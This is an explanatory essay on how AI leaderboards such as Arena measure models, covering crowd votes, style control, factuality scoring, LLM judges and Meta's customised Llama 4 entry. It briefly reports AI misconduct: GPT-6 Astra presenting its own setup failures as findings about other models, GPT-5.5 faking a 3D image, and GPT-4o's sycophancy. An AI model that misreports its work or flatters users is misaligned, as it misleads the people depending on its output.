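Some researchers seem to find crowd-voted arenas more convincing than other leaderboards. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed five doctoral students, two postdocs and one master's student, all computer science researchers. All eight preferred arenas to leaderboards with fixed questions. One liked that the prompts came from actual users, and another didn't know what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. Seven knew that developers can game fixed benchmarks, and five also mentioned that people might manipulate arena votes.

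The researchers who used rankings did so cautiously. One compared a rank to a "prior" that limited the search, a first guess to revise after trying the models. This combination of distrust and continued use seems reasonable, though Sadeghi and colleagues call it a paradox. A shopper might use customer ratings to pick three kettles to look at without believing that the top-rated one is best. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs.

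Eight interviews can reveal reasons that a survey might miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Even if the eight participants had been a random sample, a unanimous answer would be compatible with as few as 63% of researchers preferring arenas. Sadeghi and colleagues instead recruited them through one Canadian university's computer science department and personal contacts, and some already knew the interviewer. Five had known little or nothing about AI leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed participants a short visual guide to the two types. Their preference may therefore reflect which idea sounds better more than which ranking has served them well. The study also included no corporate buyers, who may use rankings differently.

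Another argument for public rankings is that they help those buyers hold developers accountable. The Next Web (2026) describes companies that must choose between many models when developers' claims are unreliable and in-house tests are slow and expensive. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in Arena, looks forward to a world in which reliability "isn't promised by vendors" but demonstrated in public. Without shared rankings, a buyer would depend largely on launch announcements, and Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks highlighted in those announcements were used by only one developer. Arena puts rival models in the same table under the same rules. Its policy is to finish any test it starts on a released model and publish the score, so the developer can't withdraw because the result looks bad.

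Developers can test several variants privately before release, but LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that fresh votes soon remove any resulting advantage. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the critique LMArena was answering, calls the site a critical platform for live evaluation.

The accountability argument is a persuasive case for independent public testing, but it doesn't favour votes over other methods. An organisation that gave every model the same private exam and published all the results would also free buyers from relying on developers. To show that buyers need a crowd-voted ranking in particular, defenders have to return to the argument about writing emails and stories, for which an exam has no answer key.

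### What defenders concede

Arena's founders have been fairly open about the limits of voting. Angelopoulos said in the 2024 interview that the site does not represent the world: "We represent the people that come and vote." The original paper said that most voters would probably be hobbyists and researchers, and that questions typed into a free chat site might differ from those in specialised work.

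The same paper acknowledges that it assessed how helpful the models were and overlooked their safety. Votes could reward unsafe behaviour, since a visitor who asks for help with something dangerous may prefer the model that provides it. Voters can also sincerely prefer a false answer. In 2026 the company responded by introducing a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, an arena for models that carry out tasks, and an index of how well models behave while doing so.

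## The view that rankings need the standards of scientific measurement

Other researchers accept the publicity and object only to poor measurement. They think a ranking that millions of people follow can still be informative if it passes the tests scientists apply to any measurement. Official inflation figures, for example, make headlines every month, and governments boast about them when they are low. Economists can still use them because statisticians define the basket of goods, sample prices from many shops and publish the result whether or not the government likes it.

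On this view, a crowd vote needs construct validity as much as a fixed benchmark does. Psychologists developed the idea for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality traits. Researchers can likewise only infer an AI model's "reasoning" from its answers, and the inference may be wrong.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers support that inference. The team searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers claimed. They found at least one weakness in almost every paper.

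Small differences between the review's percentages mean little. When a second expert repeated the work on 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its findings apply more to academic practice than to the tests in launch announcements.

### What a sound measurement requires

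A ranking needs a defined quality, and "best model" isn't one, because the best model for translating contracts may be poor at writing jokes. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about two-fifths of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical example of the problem, since one benchmark might reward a model for refusing a question about drug doses, while another might count the refusal as a failure to help. Arena's votes clearly record which of two answers a visitor preferred, but a press release misrepresents them when it calls the most preferred model the "best".

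The tasks also have to represent that quality. AIME, a school mathematics competition that AI developers often cite, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will perform on larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from the data that was easiest to get.

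GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, shows how a test can be valid for one claim and doubtful for another. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some were trained on the original questions.

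Even a well-chosen set of tasks is only a sample, so a score should come with a margin of error. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. Mercor, a company with its own leaderboards, follows better practice in its *APEX Benchmarks*. On its test of long tasks in banking, law and consulting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, give or take 4.9. The two-point lead is smaller than either margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

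A lead can also be real without meaning much. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that when a model has the highest average score, researchers may conclude only that it has the highest average. "State of the art" suggests that a model is clearly better on most tasks, which an average can't establish.

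Suppose model A scores 70 on nine tasks and 90 on a tenth, while model B scores 71 on the nine and 70 on the tenth. A wins on average, 72 to 70.9, although B is better at nine of the tasks. If the organisers dropped the tenth task, B would lead. The position paper checked for such problems in ten benchmarks with public leaderboards. It tested whether the top model's lead was large enough to matter, held across tasks and survived the removal of a dataset. At least one of these conditions failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models. Benchmarks with many tasks had the same problem.

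The paper's remedy takes little work, since researchers only have to limit their claims to what their results show. A buyer who cares about all ten tasks equally might sensibly choose A for its higher average, but needs to know that A's lead comes from one task.

Models also need to be tested under the same conditions, which their developers often don't arrange. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two launches in which neither company tested its model against the other's, because the rival model didn't exist yet. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI compared Astra mostly with its own predecessor. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, then ran the same tests on both models. Fable 5.1 came first on the evaluator's top two indices, while OpenAI's charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere else.

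The meaning of "the same conditions" is less obvious for models that carry out long tasks, because they work inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Running every model in the same scaffold isolates the models' ability, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, instead describes running each model in the strongest available scaffold for its family. This is closer to how customers use the models, but the score then measures the model and the scaffold together. Either choice is defensible if the leaderboard states it.

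Organisers should also publish all results, including disappointing ones. If two equally good models were tested on the same 20 benchmarks, luck alone would give each about ten wins. Each company could then truthfully announce its wins without mentioning its losses. A rule requiring every result to be published, accepted by everyone before testing begins, would prevent this. Several proposals for reforming Arena would apply such a rule to private testing.

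Finally, other people should be able to repeat the measurement. The handwriting method that did so much worse on Bell Labs' shared data shows why developers' own figures aren't enough. Much current benchmarking is hard even to inspect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, in its latest verdicts, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

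Good measurement would not solve every problem that critics of the attention contest raise. Many readers may ignore margins of error, as college applicants ignored the quality data in *U.S. News*. The measurement researchers' case is therefore strongest for readers willing to consider more than the rank, such as a hospital choosing a model or an official assessing one.

### Finding the ability behind the scores

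In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to test the validity of benchmarks with statistics, whereas their makers usually argue for it in words. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran openly available models through a shared set of tests.

Psychologists have long used a similar approach with people. If people who do well on one logic puzzle also do well on others, but no better than average on vocabulary, the puzzles probably draw on a shared ability. Researchers use latent factor models to find a small number of hidden abilities that could explain such patterns across many tests.

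AI models differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better on almost everything. When researchers apply a latent factor model to their scores, the main "ability" it finds is therefore often little more than size. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores rise together among primary-school pupils because both rise with age, and a statistician who left out age might conclude that a single ability explains both.

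Computer scientists have a different tool, the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size. One version condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict performance on other tasks. But it doesn't account for measurement errors, such as those caused by wrong answer keys and leaked questions, so it can fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

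Kearns combines the latent factor and scaling-law approaches in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It assumes that an AI model's size partly determines its abilities, and that those abilities determine its scores, allowing for measurement error. The combined model fit the leaderboard data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and it no longer produced the misleading factor that stood in for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

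The predictions are the more persuasive result. If an estimate of "reasoning" predicts how models will do on tests that weren't used to produce it, it probably captures something beyond the original questions. But a person still has to choose the label "reasoning" by looking at the tasks that the statistics group together and deciding what they have in common. The method also requires each model's size, which leading companies rarely disclose, so it would be hard to apply to the commercial models at the top of Arena.

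### Index scores and real work

Another way to test a ranking is to compare it with what it is supposed to predict. Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and has also tried the same models on its own employees' work.

Even before that comparison, Epoch's own figures showed that the model with the highest overall score can trail in a particular subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that bought the overall leader as a programming assistant would have chosen the model with the lower software engineering score.

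The work tests began with an Epoch researcher's attempt to hand over his job to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and checking from time to time how well AI does them. In October 2026, Epoch expanded this to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

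Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a checklist. They may have met the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. A benchmark of short questions with known answers probably wouldn't catch a mistake like that.

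People have to do much of this grading, which makes it slow. The Center for AI Safety warns that an AI judge shares the limitations of the AI workers it grades. In its example, GPT-5.5 faked a 3D image, and detecting this required opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which a judge that can't reliably use the software won't do.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two named in the title, which top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index shows employers which models lead on benchmarks, but not whether their work is good enough to use.

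A likely explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark. Hong and colleagues had found in October that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Two models could therefore be equally good at what most benchmarks test and differ a lot in the rest of the job. Even if the benchmarks are sound and the index summarises them fairly, it may be a poor guide to how well a model will do in a particular workplace.

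But a few tasks from one organisation can't show which model is better at work in general. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, two models could tie on nine and still end up 18 points apart if one got full marks on the other two and its rival got zero. If the gap between them typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% confidence interval around the average gap would stretch about 13 points either way, so a 10-point lead could be luck. Epoch's tasks also reflect the habits of a research group that makes a lot of charts. A law firm might value other things and rank the models differently.

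Another test released that month is much larger. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. They picked fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Using more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show whether these are the right fields. There are also fewer than 20 tasks per field on average, so the results for any one profession may still be unreliable.

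### Letting readers choose the weights

If a ranking depends on the tasks, readers could decide how much each kind of task should count. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool that lets readers do this with Arena's data. They used 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, and sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped into 53 categories and eight broad areas.

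About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, so the overall ranking depends heavily on what software developers want. Over a thousand prompts were simple greetings, and visitors picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the answers often barely differed.

Jung and colleagues then compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about servers and storage, so a reader interested in that subject loses little by using the overall table. It was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

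The tool shows the categories beside the ranking. A teacher could remove the programming prompts, count history twice and watch the order change. Users can also open the prompts behind a score, which helps them notice misleading category names. In a small study, ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models used the tool to choose among ten models for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered to them. Another dismissed a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes.

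These reactions suggest that people can use such a tool sensibly, but the study didn't check whether they ended up with better models. Reweighting the categories also can't correct mistaken votes. When one answer to a mathematics prompt was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues suggest that future versions let users apply different measures to different tasks, such as correctness for mathematics and preference for stories.

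Letting people choose their own weights also creates a new way to report results selectively. With 53 categories, a company could probably find a mixture that puts its model near the top, then advertise the result as a ranking for some plausible kind of customer. Buyers can fool themselves in the same way if they adjust the weights until a model they already know comes first. Setting the weights before looking at the ranking would be safer, but it would limit the exploration that the tool's designers wanted to encourage.

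People who see leaderboards as contests for attention, people who defend crowd voting and people who want stricter measurement disagree partly about values, but much of their dispute is about facts. They disagree about whether voters prefer better answers or just more pleasing ones, how reliable the top ranks are when companies can prepare for the contest, and whether money from the companies being ranked biases the results. They also disagree about what each format can show, since a vote, an exam and a game test different things. The most consequential disagreement is over which decisions a ranking can support, because evidence good enough for choosing a chatbot may be far too weak for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

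## Whether voters reward better answers or more pleasing ones

Longer answers tend to win votes, but it is hard to tell why from the votes alone. A longer answer may explain more, in which case voters are right to prefer it, or it may only look more thorough. The same doubt applies to neat formatting and a friendly tone. If presentation decides many votes, a developer can raise a model's Arena ranking by changing the style of its answers without improving their content.

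### Length, formatting and tone

Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival ranking in which users of its chat app compare answers from two unnamed models. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

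Voters also respond to tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Google model to sort chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them for fun and vote for the one that does.

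These win rates mix the effect of tone or length with the effects of everything else that differs between two answers. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about cheerfulness.

### How style control works

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 to try to separate voters' preference for better answers from their preference for more pleasing ones. At the time, many people were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes adding four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry model: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

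For each battle, the method takes the difference between the two answers on a feature and divides it by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 20/1,020, or about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gets 20/60, or about 0.33, because 20 extra tokens are much more noticeable in a short answer. After rescaling these numbers so that the features are comparable, the model predicts:

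P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two AI models, z is the list of style differences, and γ is how strongly voters respond to each difference. A computer fits all the β and γ values together. It can separate the effect of style from a model's strength because the same model writes relatively long answers in some battles and relatively short ones in others. If a model wins more often when its answers are longer, the fit attributes part of its success to length. The β values then estimate how the models would rank if their answers matched in length and formatting.

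LMArena's 2025 study of tone used the same method with more features:

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient with tone and emojis added, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |

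Length matters far more than any other feature. If the features are rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That equals about 43 rating points, more than the gap between 1st and 20th place on Arena's text board in autumn 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

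The table also shows that emojis had almost no effect once the calculation included tone and length. This contradicts the claim in Surge AI's polemic that emojis are one of the easiest ways to climb the ranking.

When style control was applied in 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so presentation had greatly affected some models' ranks but not which model won. When the controls were extended to tone and emojis in 2025, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

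### What the correction cannot remove

Style control can take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a question that requires reasoning, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The calculation includes the answer's length but not the quality of its reasoning, so it attributes some of the benefit of the explanation to length.

The adjustment can also leave a model with credit it doesn't deserve, because anything the features don't cover, such as a confident manner or an invented detail, still affects the model's score. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to settle such questions. A trial could, for instance, show some voters a short version of an answer and others a padded version with the same content.

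The correction also applies one average effect to a whole leaderboard, although people may want a long answer to one question and a short one to another. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. According to its changelog, LMArena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

### Whether voters notice errors

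Even a perfect correction for style wouldn't show whether the winning answers are true. Surge AI tried to find out by re-grading 500 votes from the leaderboard, and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two examples it describes, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

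Both voters were wrong, but two examples picked by a critic can't show how common such mistakes are. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who graded them or what it counted as disagreement, and it reports no outside check.

The 52% is almost impossible to interpret without a definition of disagreement. If voters and graders both had to choose A or B, coin flips would produce 50% disagreement, so 52% would mean the votes were no better than chance. If both could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", random choices among the four would produce 75% disagreement, so 52% would mean the votes matched the grades considerably more often than chance. On some prompts, such as a request for a poem, a voter may disagree with a grader without being mistaken.

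*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, gives clearer evidence that judges can overlook errors. Crowd workers, experts and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers, and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. But Arena's voters do reward correctness to some extent. In Jung and colleagues' mathematics prompts, 74% of votes went to the right answer, which is much better than guessing.

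### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with checks on whether answers are true. Style control had dealt with errors only indirectly, by reducing the advantage of long, polished answers that might hide them. Arena argues that rewarding good presentation is fine, and that it is better to look for errors directly.

The process starts with a random sample of battles. Software splits each answer into claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep a statement of the US president's age, for example, but not the opinion that the president is doing a good job. AI search agents then look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified answers, so that about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely should be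 true.

The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties if those claims are true overall and loses if they are false. If neither does, the battle counts only as a vote.

Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit both kinds of result. It does this by minimising a weighted error:

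total error = (1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

The weight w is 25% by default, and a small extra penalty discourages extreme ratings. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top while still reflecting people's preferences. At 100%, an answer with one true sentence would beat a detailed, useful answer that was 90% true, and a model could score well by making no claims.

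The two scores can conflict. In an invented battle, a visitor asks about the history of a bridge. Answer A is long and well organised, and makes five checkable claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20, an average of 0.65. Answer B is short and makes two, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93, an average of 0.95. The visitor votes for A, although B has the higher average.

In the ordinary ranking, A gets one win. For factuality, Arena's formula divides the gap in the averages, −0.30, by a fixed number that controls how decisive the results are. If that number is 0.2, A gets 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 0.18 of a win, and B gets 0.82.

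Suppose the models behind A and B meet many times, A wins 64% of the votes, and the factuality result is always the same as in this battle. On votes alone, A leads by 100 points. If the two error terms cover the same battles, A's combined share is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.18, or about 52.5%, and its lead falls to 17 points. If A had led by 50 points on votes, it would end up about 19 points behind. A 25% weight on factuality can therefore reorder models that voters consider clearly different.

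Arena checked more than 2 million claims for the first ranking, about 1.3 million from roughly 130,000 text battles and the rest from about 40,000 search battles. It judged 87% of the claims in text battles to be true, and 89% in search battles. The average text answer made five checkable claims. If errors occurred independently, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the real share lower, but a voter who never checks facts will still see many answers with mistakes.

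Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. The models people prefer are, if anything, slightly more accurate, which counts against Surge's claim that the votes reward invention over accuracy. But the correlation is so weak that the preference ranking is a poor guide to accuracy.

Most of the top models by preference lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Some of this is expected, because when a ranking adds a second, weakly related quality, the leaders on the first tend to drop even if they are average on the second. The differences between companies are more informative, because models with similar preference scores moved in opposite directions.

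At first, visitors saw the factuality ranking only if they selected it from a menu of filters. Otherwise, they still saw a leader chosen without fact-checking.

### Voters became harder to please

If voters' standards change, scores from different years may not mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues found a rise in "both are bad" votes, which is evidence that standards do change. They compared earlier and later verdicts on the same 2,231 pairs of models, so improvements in AI could not affect the result. The models themselves stayed the same, either because the developer had published a dated version or because anyone could download the finished model.

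The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large given that it averaged only 17.1% from May 2023 to August 2024. Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, because it was still about 1.6 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

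Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier people can't fully explain the increase. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had got used to better AI elsewhere. It is unclear from the votes whether people had raised their standards or were noticing more flaws. Across the whole site, visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly.

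A leaderboard that reported how often people found a model acceptable would therefore have been misleading, because 17 of the 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes would have appeared to get worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this false decline by estimating the monthly change from other unchanged models and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An organiser who wants to compare satisfaction across years could do the same by keeping a few old models in the contest.

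Ratings based on which answer people prefer are steadier, but they may not be completely immune. Chen and colleagues counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side when calculating their ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and that such votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, roughly the change during the 2024 part of the study. Its rating lead would shrink from about 75 points to 59, even though nobody's preference between the two models had changed.

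A model rated 500 points above one from 2023 should win a large majority of votes against it, but the gap does not show that people are more satisfied with AI than they were in 2023. The study's data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters have kept getting harsher since then.

### AI judges have biases of their own

Developers who distrust voters can ask an AI model to choose the better answer instead. This is fast and cheap, but Arena reported in September 2026 that models chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose in 40% of comparisons would choose its own in 68%.

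Some of this self-preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that those answers are often objectively better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also warns that flawed experimental design has inflated many measurements of self-preference. Arena's comparison with human votes helps separate bias from justified preference, because people should also favour a plainly better answer. It isn't conclusive, since a strong model may notice an error in a rival's answer that a human voter missed.

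AI judges share some of the voters' weaknesses. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's guidance that these judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to formatting and miss unsafe or incorrect statements. Swapping the order of the answers can also change their choices. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment (how well a model behaves as people want it to).

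Arena's factuality ranking also depends on AI judgment, but the AI's task is narrower. An agent's preferences have less influence when it checks the height of a tower against web pages than when it decides which of two essays is better.

### When a developer trains for approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began a full rollback because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

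User feedback contributed in two ways. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that such ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse. Before the release, OpenAI also tested the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

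The votes were only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's other tests looked good partly because none of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

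The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions Arena. The episode is therefore evidence about training on approval in general, not about a company trying to climb a leaderboard. But Arena votes are also short-term feedback, because visitors judge an answer before they can see how its advice turns out.

Arena's corrections would address only part of the problem. Style control can adjust for a cheerful tone if it includes tone as a feature, but it would not adjust for a calm answer that encourages someone to quit a job on impulse. The factuality ranking would not cover a sentence such as "your plan is brilliant", because it is an opinion that can't be checked.

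## How stable the top ranks are and how entrants can raise them

About three weeks before OpenAI finished an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, Meta entered the arena with a model it had tuned to please voters. Meta released a different model to the public under nearly the same name.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch post, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports an LMArena rating of 1,417, enough for second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", and Meta did not explain how this version differed from the downloadable one.

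Testers soon found that Maverick performed differently on LMArena than elsewhere. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat. The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had entered the model under the accurate name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

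LMArena still objected that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", in a statement the blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. It thought Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to update its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the site.

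The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the answers in the battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. By 12 April, the downloadable version was ranked separately, in 32nd place.

That rank may be too low. The Decoder points out that many models had almost the same score, and that some older Qwen models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the downloadable version 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at its release. The two lists contain different models, so the positions aren't strictly comparable, but both are well below second place.

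Some critics also accused Meta of training the model on test questions, which its head of generative AI denied. Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account supports the complaint about switching models but not the accusation of training on test questions.

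### Private tests before the launch

Later that April, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested an estimated 27 unreleased models on the site before the launch. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They began asking questions in late 2024, when one of those models seemed to get unusually few battles, and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

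The study covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, the team collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this question wrongly, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 43 private variants, including 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten, and the team found none from academic laboratories. Meta may look more unusual than it was, because these months preceded a big Meta launch.

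A developer could release its preferred variant and leave the other variants' scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues suspect that developers had been doing this for some time, because the top-ranked model sometimes changed within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. A week is too short to build a new model, so Google was probably testing several at once.

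The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to that model, so it learns more about what visitors ask when its model is in more battles.

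To estimate how much this knowledge helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They then compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, fell slightly.

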